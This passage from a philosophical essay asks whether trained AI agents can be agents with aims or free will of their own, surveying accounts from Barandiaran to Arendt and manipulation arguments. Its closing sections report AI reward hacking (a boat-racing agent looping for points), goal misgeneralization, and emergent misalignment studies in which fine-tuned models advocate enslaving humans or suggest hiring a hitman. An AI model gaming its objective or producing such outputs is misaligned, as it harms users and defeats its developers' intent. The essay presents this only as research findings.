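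It must also be the source of its interactions with its surroundings. This is difficult to define. The system can't be the source simply because it supplies the energy, since a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. A statistical measure of what influences what doesn't work well either, because a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it move in almost the same way on the way down. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look at who changes the conditions of the interaction:

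d*S*/d*t* = *F*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*<sub>*T*</sub>(*S*)

The first two equations describe how the system's state *S* and the environment's state *E* affect each other under a set of conditions *Q*. The third breaks the symmetry between them because, during some period *T*, the system changes one of those conditions, *p*, depending on its own state. The diver's leg muscles change *p* by ending contact with the ground, after which gravity drives the motion. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often chooses what to treat as a condition and what as part of the state, so the test is less objective than the equations make it look.

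Finally, the system must act according to norms of its own. A planet can't fail to obey gravity, but a bacterium can fail to find food, and then it dies. The norm follows from what the bacterium needs to keep going. A standard that a designer or observer applies from outside doesn't count, so a system that only optimises a function somebody else has fixed is not an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues illustrate the conditions with cases like these:

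| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

(The person with tremors is of course an agent in other respects. The table is about the tremors.)

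The thermostat fails the test for acting on its own, since a factory assembled it and the householder chose the temperature. The language-model agent fails for similar reasons. If the company switches it off, its weights remain intact on a disk. Slow business at the shop hurts the company but does not affect the agent.

Being alive is enough to meet the conditions, but it isn't necessary. Barandiaran and colleagues think that a pattern of habits might sustain itself in the required way, and Tomczyk uses the same approach in *I Act Therefore I Live?* to argue that groups and combinations of people and machines can be autonomous agents. Gordon Pask's iron threads had more at stake than any ordinary program, because they dissolved when they carried no current. A program could also come closer than today's do if it had to earn the money for its own servers and shut down for good when the money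 ran out. It would need the servers to earn the money that kept them running. It would then have a norm that follows from its own continued existence, even if somebody had set it up that way.

### The case that machines only mimic agency

Jaeger starts from the same biology but separates organisms from machines much more sharply. An organism's basic goal is to stay alive, and "nobody told it to do so". He argues that an algorithm's goals always come from outside, because people supply its instructions, its data and the computer it runs on. He grants that a program can choose between tasks without human help, but says it still does so on someone's behalf. He would therefore drop the term "AI agent" and call the whole field "algorithmic mimicry".

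Jaeger's second argument is about bodies. Engineers separate software from hardware so that the same program can run on many machines. A cell has no such separation. Its enzymes read the DNA that specifies those same enzymes. But they work only after they fold, and the folding depends on the chemistry of the whole cell, which the DNA doesn't specify. Jaeger thinks putting a program into a robot doesn't remove the separation. He adds an argument he made with Roli and Kauffman, that algorithms can't handle a world whose possibilities nobody can list.

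Jaeger accepts that programs can simulate self-production, which computer scientists have done for decades, but he denies that such a simulation would be an agent. Whether he is right depends on what agency is. If it consists in physically making oneself, he is right, because simulating that process doesn't make it happen, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. If agency consists in choosing what to do in light of a goal, it is more like chess, which a simulated player really does play, and the agent that spent $80 of real money really did make a purchase.

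Whether Jaeger is right that algorithms can't set their own goals also depends on what it means to set a goal. The agent gave itself the goal of making the pictures smaller. Jaeger would say that this goal served the company's goal, and he could say the same about any intermediate goal, however surprising, as long as a person supplied the first one. But a bacterium didn't choose its goal of surviving, and it can't swap that goal for another. The goal is its own because it arises from how the bacterium works, not because the bacterium set it. Most people who say that machines can't set their own goals probably mean that machines can't choose them, but a bacterium can't choose its goals either.

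In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), the entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith go even further, concluding that machines will never have a will. They argue that an immensely complex system of brain and body produces the human mind, that nobody can describe such a system mathematically in a way that predicts its behaviour, and that engineers can put into a computer only what they can describe mathematically. The last step is doubtful, because training produced language models that translate well even though nobody had a mathematical description of how to translate a novel. This doesn't show that training could produce a will, only that the lack of a description can't rule one out.

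### Agency by degrees

Other philosophers think some machines are already agents, at least to some extent. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) defends engineers' habit of calling reinforcement learning systems agents. He contrasts them with systems trained by supervised learning, which learn from examples paired with the right answers. Both kinds learn to respond differently to different inputs, which the American philosopher Fred Dretske considered enough for agency. But only reinforcement learning is sensitive to what an output is good for later.

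A hypothetical delivery robot with a low battery can deliver one more parcel for 2 points and then stop, or recharge for no points and then deliver three parcels for a total of 6. In supervised learning, a trainer labels "recharge" as the right answer, and the robot learns to give that answer when the battery is low. Nothing in its training connects recharging with the parcels. As Butlin puts it, supervised systems merely learn to produce better outputs in response to individual inputs. In reinforcement learning, the robot becomes more likely to recharge because recharging led to 6 points.

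By this reasoning, a language model that has only learned to predict text is not an agent, but one that developers then trained by reinforcement on long tasks may be. Thermostats and bacteria are not agents because they don't learn such connections. A bacterium's swimming is useful, but evolution selected it. Developers can also train a second model to copy the outputs of one trained by reinforcement. If the copy were perfect, the two would behave identically for the whole week, but only the first would have learned by trying things and seeing what they led to. The account would then have the awkward consequence of treating them differently.

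Dung thinks that no single property captures agency, so he measures it along five dimensions.

| Dimension | What it means | Who has at least a little |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states and keeping to them when disturbed | All living things, chess programs |
| Autonomy | Starting one's own behaviour and learning about the world | All animals, game-playing programs trained by reinforcement |
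| Efficacy | Affecting the world without somebody else's help | All animals, some robots |
| Planning | Using learned means to reach later goals | Clever animals such as scrub jays, reinforcement learning systems |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons that one can reflect on | Humans, perhaps some other animals |

Dung allows for levels within a dimension. A system has goals in the minimal sense if assuming that it has them helps to predict its behaviour, so a chess program qualifies and a pocket calculator doesn't. A higher level requires the system to represent possible outcomes, how good they are and which actions lead to them. A driver who takes the usual road out of habit is acting at the lower level, but moves to the higher one on hearing that the road is closed and comparing two detours.

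Dung rates ChatGPT low on autonomy because it does nothing until somebody writes to it. He also says language models only produce text, so they have no efficacy unless developers add something to them. Developers have made such additions to the agent in the online shop. It still needed a request on Monday, but then it worked for a week, changed files, spent money and took steps that were useful only later. It therefore scores well above the bacterium on planning and has at least some efficacy. It is unclear whether the agent has any intentionality, which for Dung means holding beliefs and being able to endorse or reject one's own reasons. Its notes may contain a sentence such as "I was wrong about the database", but developers would have to find out whether such sentences guide what it does next.

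Dung's approach lets two people agree that a system plans well and has little autonomy without first agreeing on whether it is "really" an agent. It can't settle which dimension matters most, so someone who thinks only reasons count won't be persuaded by high scores on the other four.

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) returns to a single property, the ability to model the results of acting in different ways. The agent that writes down what each of three changes would do to loading times seems to have this ability. The thermostat doesn't, and the bacterium probably doesn't either, since it only responds to whether the sugar is increasing.

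### Free will as the best explanation

The philosopher Christian List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that some machines may even have free will. His requirements are modest. The system must act on something like beliefs and desires, it must have alternatives to choose from, and what it does must depend on those beliefs and desires. To decide whether a system meets these conditions, List asks whether we need to assume that it does in order to explain its behaviour well. He takes this approach from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

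Someone raising an arm in a committee vote is an example. We could in principle explain the movement by describing every nerve cell. But the person would have raised the same arm with slightly different cells firing, and would not have raised it without the intention to vote yes. The intention is therefore the better explanation. List thinks that the same can be true of a program, even though there is also a complete description of it at the level of the processor. (He argues that a choice can be open at the level of beliefs and goals even if the processor is deterministic.)

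The thermostat fails because its bending strip explains everything it does, and saying that it "wants" the room at 20 °C adds nothing. List says the same about a simple chess computer. A bacterium would presumably fail as well, since biologists can explain how *E. coli* swims in terms of a fairly small number of proteins. Nobody can usefully explain the agent's purchase on Wednesday by going through billions of weights. It is much easier to say that the agent believed the pictures were slowing the shop down and was trying to speed it up.

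A critic could object that this makes free will depend on how much the observers understand, as the Lovelace Test does with originality. List answers that a good explanation can be evidence of a capacity without being the capacity itself, as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. This helps, but it means that we could be wrong about a system we can't explain in any other way, because it might work like a thermostat but be too complex for us to tell.

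Another objection is that language models don't have stable beliefs, because rewording a question may change their answers. List treats this as largely an empirical matter. He cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found internal units in language models that reliably encoded places and dates. He also doesn't think that waiting for a prompt rules out agency, and compares systems that do so to a hibernating animal, whose agency is only dormant.

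According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, the philosopher and psychologist Frank Martela applied List's three conditions to Voyager, a program that uses a language model to play the video game Minecraft, and to a fictional killer drone. He concluded that both meet all three conditions and that people must assume the latest agents have free will in order to understand and predict them. The drone is no evidence about real machines, because its author decides what it can do. Voyager is a better example because it proposes its own next tasks. But its developers told it to discover as many different things as possible, so Jaeger could fairly reply that it proposes tasks on their behalf.

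*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* accepts List's conditions as necessary but describes a system that meets them as functionally autonomous. Strong free will would also require the system to revise its ultimate goals in light of its values, which the paper claims is impossible without consciousness and emotions such as resentment and gratitude. It is reasonable to require such revision, and this would exclude the shop agent unless it could question whether faster loading was worthwhile. The link to consciousness is harder to defend, because a system without feelings might still compare two of its goals and give one up. List treats free will and consciousness as separate.

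### Beginning something new

Hannah Arendt (1906–1975), a German-American political thinker, had a different idea of action, the closest of these accounts to Lovelace's word "originate". In *The Human Condition* (1958) she wrote that to act is to begin something that nobody could have expected from what came before. She linked this ability to birth, since each person arrives as a newcomer and can start something new. She contrasted action with automatic processes, including habits, routines and machines, which run on until someone interrupts them.

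They also included the processes of life. Arendt thought of eating, growing and decaying as an endless cycle that people share with other organisms, and she did not count keeping oneself alive as action. Jaeger considers the bacterium an agent because of its metabolism, but by Arendt's definition metabolism is not action.

The agent's purchase on Wednesday was unexpected, but for Arendt an action must also show other people who the actor is and take place among people who can respond to it. She would probably have said that the company's manager began something on Monday and that the agent was part of what followed. She thought the giant computers of her own day proved only that some philosophers had been wrong to consider calculating consequences the highest human ability.

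Her standard is hard to apply because she gives no test for whether someone has begun something or merely continued a process nobody had noticed. It is also so high that many people go to work for weeks without acting in her sense.

### Where the verdicts part

The table applies the accounts to the three cases. Many entries are inferences, since few of these writers discuss all three. The table omits Landgrebe and Smith because they offer an argument about machines, not a test that could also be applied to a bacterium.

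| Account | Thermostat | Bacterium | Week-long agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | No autonomy | Very little | A fair amount |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Jaeger | No | Yes | No |
| Butlin | No | Probably not | Yes, if trained by reinforcement |
| Dung | Almost none | A little | More, on most dimensions |
| *Agency as a functional kind* | No | Probably not | Probably |
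| List | No | Probably not | Possibly |
| Arendt | No | No | No |

The thermostat does poorly on every account. The bacterium and the agent get nearly opposite verdicts, because the biological accounts depend on whether a system has something to lose and most of the others depend on how it chooses. The bacterium does better on the biological accounts because it can die, even though it hardly chooses. The agent does better on most of the others because it compares options all week, even though it loses nothing if it fails.

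Some of these disagreements are about facts. Researchers can test whether a model has stable internal states that guide its actions by changing such a state and checking whether the actions change to match. If the actions don't change to match, List's case for that model fails. Butlin's criterion is whether the model was trained with reinforcement learning, which its developer can confirm or deny. Jaeger predicts that general intelligence, if it comes at all, will come out of a biological laboratory, and a sufficiently capable program could prove him wrong.

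But a more capable program would not prove Jaeger wrong about agency. He and List could agree on a complete record of the agent's week, including every command, note and internal calculation, and Jaeger would still say that the agent had no goals of its own, because it has no life to maintain. This part of the dispute is about what the word "agent" should mean. Jaeger's definition highlights how different organisms are from programs, while List's helps people predict what a complicated program will do next.

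Martela suggests that moral responsibility may move from the developer to the AI. But Jaeger and List can disagree about whether an agent acted on its own and still agree that people are responsible for what it does. If the picture service leaked its customers' private photographs, Jaeger would blame people, because he thinks nobody else acted. List would also hold the company responsible, because he thinks responsibility requires a capacity for moral thinking as well as free will, and he does not claim that present systems have that capacity.

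## Does being designed by someone else stop a system's acts from being its own?

Children don't choose their genes or their parents, and we don't usually conclude that everything they do as adults is somebody else's act. This is a reason to doubt the argument that whatever a machine does is really its designers' doing because they designed it.

According to Burck, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first artificial intelligence programs, argued in the 1960s that a person is no more or less determinate than a computer. In their view, genes program a person at birth, and after that his talents and other traits depend on how he absorbs and uses life's inputs. To show how much a program lacks, Burck listed what a creative person brings to his work besides intellect, including "the terrible temper of his mother's grandfather" and an overactive thyroid, but nobody chooses these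 things either.

Burck also described how Geoffrey Clarkson of MIT analysed the steps an investment officer took to choose shares, then wrote a program that took similar steps. In several tests, the program predicted the officer's choices very accurately, including which shares he chose and how many. The choices were still the officer's, since he would have made them even if Clarkson had never written the program. A person's act is therefore still their own when someone else can predict it, and it is hard to see why this should be different for a machine.

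Newell and Simon's comparison works well against the view that a system's acts are its own only if it chose its starting point. It is weaker against an objection to deliberate design, because engineers build machines for a purpose, while nobody designed a person's genes.

### Samuel's regress

Samuel's 1960 argument against machine wills was mostly about where a machine's goals come from. Suppose a draughts program has the goal of winning. Samuel would say this goal is the programmer's, because he put it in. If the program picks its own goals instead, it needs a rule for picking them, and the programmer supplied that rule too. If it can change the rule, it needs another rule for doing so. However many levels the programmer adds, he supplied the top one, so on Samuel's argument the machine never gets a will of its own.

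Douglas Hofstadter answered Samuel's argument in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) by comparing it to an 1895 dialogue by Lewis Carroll. In the dialogue, a Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. The Tortoise refuses to conclude that the two sides are equal until Achilles writes down a further premise, that if both statements are true, the conclusion is true. Achilles adds it, but the Tortoise then wants another premise, that if all three statements are true, the conclusion is true, and the demands for further premises never end.

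People reach conclusions because at some point the brain simply draws them. Nerve cells follow the laws of physics and don't need a rule that permits them to fire. Hofstadter pointed out that the same is true of computers. A processor adds two numbers because of how its circuits work, without first looking up an instruction to obey instructions.

Hofstadter then applied Samuel's standard to people. If having a will requires choosing one's own wants, and choosing how to choose them, then no person has a will. Yet people do want things, and their wants come from brains they did not design. He concluded that Samuel had not identified a difference between people and machines.

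This is a good answer to the regress. Hofstadter also predicted that machines would one day have wills because of how their hardware and software would work together on many levels. That may be true, but refuting Samuel doesn't show that it is.

Samuel had tried to block this kind of answer by saying that it requires believing either in magic or that the human will is an illusion. In the passage that Today in Science History quotes, he paired the illusion with the belief that people's actions are "as mechanical as the machine's". But a compatibilist can accept that human actions are mechanical and still think that the human will is real. Compatibilists hold that people could act freely and be responsible for what they do even if determinism were true, that is, if the past and the laws of nature allowed only one future. Incompatibilists deny this.

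Turing had faced the same problem in his 1951 talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?* Behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, but a program completely determines what a digital computer does. He suggested that the feeling of free will may be an illusion, or that people may really have free will but nobody can tell this from their behaviour. In the second case, even a perfect imitation of a person would be "a mere sham". He didn't know how to decide between these possibilities, and he didn't mention compatibilism.

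Turing thought that a machine that imitates a person must appear to have free will. He suggested making its behaviour depend on a roulette wheel, a supply of radium, or some mechanism that observers don't know about. He claimed only that this would produce the appearance of free will. Chance doesn't make an act a system's own. Developers usually let a language model pick its words partly at random, but nobody thinks that turning up the randomness gives the model a will.

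### Diana and Professor Plum

To test whether deliberate design matters, philosophers have invented cases in which one person secretly shapes another. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) surveys the best known of them.

In a case by the American philosopher Alfred Mele, a goddess called Diana knows the laws of her deterministic universe and its exact state. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She works out which zygote (fertilised egg) would grow into someone who brings the event about, and creates that zygote in a woman called Mary. It grows into Ernie. Thirty years later Ernie thinks the matter over, judges that a certain act is best, and performs it, as Diana planned. In Mele's full description, which Fischer (2011), in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, quotes, Ernie is mentally healthy, has ideal self-control and deliberates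 reliably. Mele then sets out this argument:

1. Because of the way Diana produced his zygote, Ernie is not free and is not morally responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between the way Ernie's zygote came to exist and the way any normal zygote does in a deterministic universe.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe is free or morally responsible.

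Mele himself is undecided about the conclusion, because he is undecided about the first premise.

Derk Pereboom, another American philosopher, describes four cases in which Professor Plum decides to kill White for selfish reasons. In each case Plum meets the usual compatibilist conditions. For example, he can respond to reasons, and he approves of his own motives. The cases differ only in what made him selfish.

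| Case | Why Plum reasons selfishly |
|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button just before he starts to reason |
| 2 | Manipulators programmed him in advance to reason this way |
| 3 | He grew up in a selfish society, which gave him these tendencies |
| 4 | Ordinary causes in a deterministic world gave him the same tendencies |

Pereboom's first premise is that Plum is not responsible when the neuroscientists press the button. His second is that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that matters to responsibility. It follows that Plum isn't responsible in the ordinary case either. Pereboom thinks the best explanation in all four cases is that causes beyond Plum's control determined his decision.

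Neither argument supports denying free action to machines alone. If the arguments work, ordinary people in a deterministic world act no more freely than Ernie. Someone who thinks design deprives machines of something people have must accept that Ernie is unfree and then explain how he differs from everyone else.

### Can a designed person be free?

Michael McKenna answers Pereboom by working backwards from the ordinary case. An open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible in that case, so they should be undecided. If neighbouring cases don't differ in any way that matters, they should also be undecided about Plum and the button. Philosophers who argue this way often add real examples of people whose values changed radically without their planning it, as some new parents and religious converts report. We normally treat what such people do afterwards as their own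 acts.

Fischer gives Mele a similar answer. He imagines that Ernie's parents conceived him by accident while using contraception, which is plainly irrelevant to whether Ernie is responsible for something he does thirty years later. Fischer then changes the parents' intentions step by step. They want a child, then a particular kind of child, and finally they have sex at a particular moment because they believe this will lead Ernie to perform that very act. Fischer sees no step at which Ernie stops being responsible, so he thinks Diana's intentions don't matter either. He admits that someone who starts with Diana can follow the steps in the opposite direction, and calls the result a stalemate.

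However, John and Mary would be lucky if their plan worked, while Diana knows what she is doing. If she had wanted a different act, she could have made a different zygote. Fischer can answer with another of his examples, in which a random-number generator triggers a robot to implant the zygote at a fertility clinic. If Diana takes the robot's place and implants the same zygote, Ernie's life goes exactly as it would have gone, so her plan changes nothing about how he thinks or decides.

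A manipulated person's freedom is harder to defend when the manipulator intervenes close to the act. If a scientist moves Plum's arm by remote control to fire a gun, hardly anyone would say that Plum killed White. A critic can then move the intervention back from the arm to the decision, and from the decision to the reasoning, and ask at which step the act becomes Plum's. Buckareff argues in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that the manipulator's activity changes the process that produces the behaviour, so that the behaviour no longer counts as the victim's intentional action. This could explain the button case but not Ernie's, because Diana had finished her work long before he made any decision.

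### Bypassing a person's judgement

Other compatibilists look for a relevant difference between manipulated people and everyone else. Mele describes Chuck, who enjoys killing people and who, when younger, freely set out to get rid of his doubts about cruelty. Sally is exceptionally kind until psychologists replace her values with Chuck's overnight. The next day she feels a surprising desire to kill a neighbour, finds that it fits her values, and kills him. Many people would blame Chuck and not Sally, although their motives are now much alike. One explanation is that Chuck helped shape his own values, while the psychologists bypassed Sally's judgement.

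The difference could also be that somebody manipulated Sally. Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, describes a prominent reply on which responsibility requires the absence of intentional manipulation. But suppose an electrical storm changes a kind woman's values overnight in the same way. If she is no more responsible than Sally, the psychologists' intentions can't be the whole explanation. De Marco and Cyr treat such natural-force cases as a typical problem for theories that focus on the manipulator. Xiaofei Liu has argued that the cases favour those theories over ones about bypassing, but De Marco disputes this in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*.

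Bypassing can't explain what would be wrong with Ernie, because he had no judgement to bypass when Diana made the zygote. A compatibilist can consistently excuse Sally and hold Ernie responsible. In *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, McKenna nevertheless thinks it is unwise to answer Pereboom by looking for a difference. De Marco and Cyr say the usual worry is that incompatibilists can rewrite the story so that the victim meets whatever condition the compatibilist proposes.

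Most of this debate is about responsibility, which is not quite the same as whether an act is a person's own. Fischer suggests that people who excuse manipulated agents are really responding to a lack of autonomy, which he doesn't think responsibility requires. If he is right, manipulation could make people's acts less their own even if they remain responsible for them.

People may also excuse the victim because they blame the manipulator, as if there were a fixed amount of blame to share out. But two people who plan a robbery together can both be fully to blame. It is easy to make the same mistake about machines. A company may deserve all the criticism it gets for what its agent did, but it doesn't follow that the agent did nothing.

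### When designers intend only the objective

The developers of a trained system usually know much less about what it will do than Diana knew about Ernie. The hypothetical agent that worked on an online shop for a week bought an $80 picture service that nobody had suggested. Its developers had chosen an objective and a training procedure, but they didn't plan the purchase or know about it. In this respect the agent is more like the Plum who grew up in a selfish society than like Ernie. So people who think Ernie's act isn't his own because Diana planned it have less reason to say the same about the purchase. They would have more reason if the developers owned the picture service and had trained the agent to buy from it.

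Developers have far more power over a model than a society has over a child. A training procedure can test the model's behaviour millions of times and adjust its weights after each batch of tests. Parents raise a child who already wants things, ignores much of what they say and eventually leaves home. This difference matters to anyone who thinks that close control by a designer makes an act less one's own, but it is a difference of degree, and developers still don't choose each of the model's acts.

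If the problem is bypassed judgement, the stage of training matters. A model starts with random weights, so at first it has no judgement to bypass. Later training may be different. Suppose developers train a model until it consistently refuses to write fake reviews, then train it again until it writes them. If the model already had anything that deserved to be called judgement, the developers bypassed that judgement in the second round, as the psychologists did with Sally. The willingness to write fake reviews would then be less the model's own than the earlier refusal, even though both came from training.

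On McKenna's approach, if a model met all the other conditions for acting freely, its developers having chosen its objective would not be a decisive reason to say that it wasn't free. Harry Frankfurt went further and wrote that how freely a person acts does not depend on "the origin of the conditions" that lead him to choose.

### Ultimate origins

Determinism may not be what makes manipulation troubling. In a variant of another of Mele's cases, psychologists do to a kind woman called Paru what they did to Sally, but chance plays a part in her universe. Until the last moment, she might kill a neighbour, kill his twin or fall unconscious. She kills one of the twins, and she seems no more responsible than Sally. Perhaps manipulation is troubling because people don't make themselves, which is true whether or not determinism is.

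The British philosopher Galen Strawson argued in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994) that this problem affects everybody. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People do what they do because of the way they are.
2. To be ultimately responsible for what they do, they must be ultimately responsible for the way they are, at least in certain mental respects.
3. Nobody can be. To choose their own character, people would need earlier preferences to choose by, and they would have to be responsible for those too.
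4. So nobody is ultimately responsible for what they do.

Adding chance doesn't make a system responsible for its acts, because nobody is responsible for luck. A trained system fails Strawson's test because it chose neither its objective nor its starting weights, but the engineers who trained it fail the test too. This is a problem for Samuel, who said that a machine's intentions are the programmer's. If an intention belongs to whoever it came from, the programmer's intentions belong to his parents and teachers, and theirs to earlier generations, without ever reaching someone who owns an intention outright.

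Many philosophers deny that ordinary responsibility requires meeting Strawson's extremely high standard. Huoranszki argues in *Physical Determinism, Zygote-Manipulation and Responsible Agency* that people's lack of control over their own zygotes undermines their responsibility only in exceptional conditions.

Daniel Dennett thought people should care about control, not ultimate origins. In *Elbow Room* (1984), he argued that determinism frightens people partly because they imagine it as someone who controls them, such as a puppeteer or a wicked neurosurgeon. On his account, controlling a thing means being able to put it into whichever of its normal states one wants. The past has no desires and can't react to what a person does, so it doesn't control anyone, even if it causes everything they do. People can control themselves if they can notice what is happening and adjust.

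In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), Dennett answered the demand for an ultimate origin with a joke argument that there have never been any mammals, since every mammal has a mammal for a mother and there can't have been infinitely many. The mistake is to look for a sharp beginning, when mammals evolved gradually from animals that were not mammals. Dennett thought that a responsible adult likewise develops gradually from a baby who isn't responsible for anything.

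By Dennett's standard, other people's control over a trained system changes over time. During training, the developers check what it does and correct it. While it works alone on the shop, nobody steers it from hour to hour, and it makes the adjustments itself. If an employee approves every command, people again have much of the control. The model's design is the same in both situations, so it can't explain the difference. Diana is an awkward case for Dennett because she got the act she wanted by choosing the right zygote, and so has no need to watch Ernie. Developers can't do the same, because they can't predict thirty years of behaviour.

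Dennett's comparison also leaves a difference between people and most trained systems in how far they can shape themselves. Children don't choose where they start, but a ten-year-old who decides to stop lying may become a more honest adult. A model whose weights stay fixed after release can do little to change itself, apart from writing notes that it reads later. During reinforcement learning, its own attempts affect what it becomes, but the procedure strengthens whatever scores well, whether or not the model has any view of the result. This limited control is a better reason to doubt that a model's acts are fully its own, and it doesn't depend on who designed the model. There would be less reason to doubt this of a machine that helped decide what to learn next.

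Even if design doesn't rule out agency, a given machine may still lack it. Mele invented Ernie, so he could stipulate that Ernie is a healthy adult who deliberates well. He was asking whether an unusual origin takes freedom away from someone who has everything else that freedom requires. A thermostat also has a designer, but Ernie's story gives no reason to think that a thermostat deliberates. Researchers would have to study a particular machine to find out whether it has the abilities that Mele stipulated for Ernie.

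## Where do a trained machine's aims come from?

Developers choose the objective they train a system on, but they don't directly choose what the system will pursue afterwards. On the aims reading, whatever a machine pursues is something its designers wanted or derives from something they wanted. We can test this by tracing particular aims to their source. Designers may have given the system an aim, or the system may have derived it as a means to an aim it already had, learned it by accident because of a quirk in its training, or copied it from people or other machines.

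### Points instead of racing

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent from about ten years earlier that played a boat-racing video game. The agent learned to collect the same few targets over and over and never finished the course.

A made-up example shows why this can happen. Suppose each target is worth 100 points and a boat passes 15 of them in a one-minute race, scoring 1,500 points. Three of the targets are close together and reappear every five seconds. A boat that circles among those three can hit 36 targets in a minute and score 3,600 points, so circling is better if the objective is points.

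The agent pursued the aim people gave it, but nobody wanted the result. The people who set the aim had used points as a stand-in for racing well, much as the makers of the hospital algorithm used cost as a stand-in for need.

Such cases have long been familiar to people who breed programs by simulated evolution. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects their stories, including some in which evolving programs subverted the researchers' intentions or exposed unnoticed bugs. The collection can't show how often this happens, because researchers usually fix the bug without publishing the surprise, and people presumably remember the more striking stories.

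### The right objective and the wrong lesson

A better objective would have fixed the boat. In the next case the objective was already right.

CoinRun is a simple video game that researchers built to test how well agents cope with levels they haven't seen before. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a character that starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle ends the level, and the only reward is for reaching the coin.

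In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels like these, then tested them with the coin in a random place. The agents could still get past the obstacles, but they tended to miss the coin and run to the right-hand end.

During training, heading for the coin and heading for the right-hand end earned the reward in exactly the same cases. The training procedure adjusts the weights using only the reward, so it could not favour one habit over the other. Running right is probably also easier to learn than recognising a coin.

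The problem is easy to fix once someone knows about it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins scattered over only the rightmost 20% of each level later went for the coin wherever it was. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained with another learning method went for moved coins without receiving any reward information in the new levels.

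But these researchers already knew which two things to separate. A developer who trains a language model on millions of tasks can't list everything that happened to coincide with success.

"Goal" may also be too strong a word for what the agents learned. They may have had a habit of moving right whenever nothing was in the way, which would look the same from outside. Either way, they reliably reached a different result from the one the designers had rewarded. That result arguably came from the designers' decision to put every coin at the right-hand end, but the designers did not intend for agents to run past coins.

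### Insecure code and murderous advice

A language model can learn much more than a wrong direction. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each example, a user asked for help with code, and the answer contained a security flaw without mentioning it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks it had not seen.

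Its answers also changed on subjects unrelated to code. It sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested that a user who had had enough of their husband hire a hitman. On a selected set of harmless questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, or clearly in conflict with human values. The original model gave no such answers. With the newer GPT-4.1 the rate was about 50%, while weaker models hardly showed such behaviour. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment, because machine-learning researchers use "emergent" for unexpected behaviour that appears only in sufficiently large or capable models.

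Three control experiments helped to narrow down the cause.

| Further training | Similar broad misalignment? |
|---|---|
| Insecure code that the user had not asked for | Yes |
| Secure code | No |
| Examples of complying with harmful requests | No |
| The same insecure code, requested by the user, for example for teaching | No |

The last row is the most informative, because its code was the same as in the first row. Betley and colleagues suggest that the result depends on the intention the examples seem to show. Someone who secretly puts security holes in a customer's program is probably untrustworthy in other ways too, but the same isn't true of a teacher who writes a flawed program for a class.

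They found a similar effect with numbers. They told a model to be evil and had it continue number sequences. It produced many numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Then they deleted the instruction and trained GPT-4o on the sequences alone. The new model also gave misaligned answers, mostly when a question had the same format as the training examples. Insecure-code models were likewise more misaligned when they had to answer in the form of code, so the change was broad but depended on how people asked.

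Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model, which had never been trained to behave well. This is evidence against one popular explanation, that companies create the problem when they train models to behave well, because this teaches a sharp distinction between good and bad behaviour that later training can reverse.

Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a blog summary of later research, gives another explanation. Different training runs arrived at the same internal pattern for general bad behaviour, which fitted the training examples better than a narrow pattern did. "Behave badly" may be easier to learn than "write insecure code for people who don't suspect it, and otherwise behave well". This account is second-hand, so it is only a lead. The blog also reports that AI safety experts surveyed before the experiments failed to predict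 the result. If so, this case counts against even the weaker form of the foresight reading ("could readily know").

It is less clear that the model acquired an aim. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as "non-goal-directed". A model that writes in favour of enslaving people isn't taking any steps to enslave them, and 80% of GPT-4o's answers on the selected questions were not misaligned. The experiment is strong evidence that narrow training can have broad effects nobody intended, but only weak evidence that such training can give a machine a purpose. A company would not deliberately use such data, though it might do so by mistake. Betley and colleagues mention that other researchers got the same effect from bad medical advice and from training that taught models to exploit their objectives. Developers could easily teach a model to exploit its objectives without meaning to.

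### Stories about machines

A model that starts behaving like a villain must have learned how villains behave. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a language model learns to simulate many characters when it first learns to predict text. Later training brings out one of them, the helpful assistant, and refines it. By this account, training on the insecure code would have moved GPT-4o towards a nastier character it could already imitate.

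People have written a great deal about machines that deceive their makers or refuse to be switched off. A model trained on those texts might act like the machines in them when it has to play an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text, varying only the text about AI.

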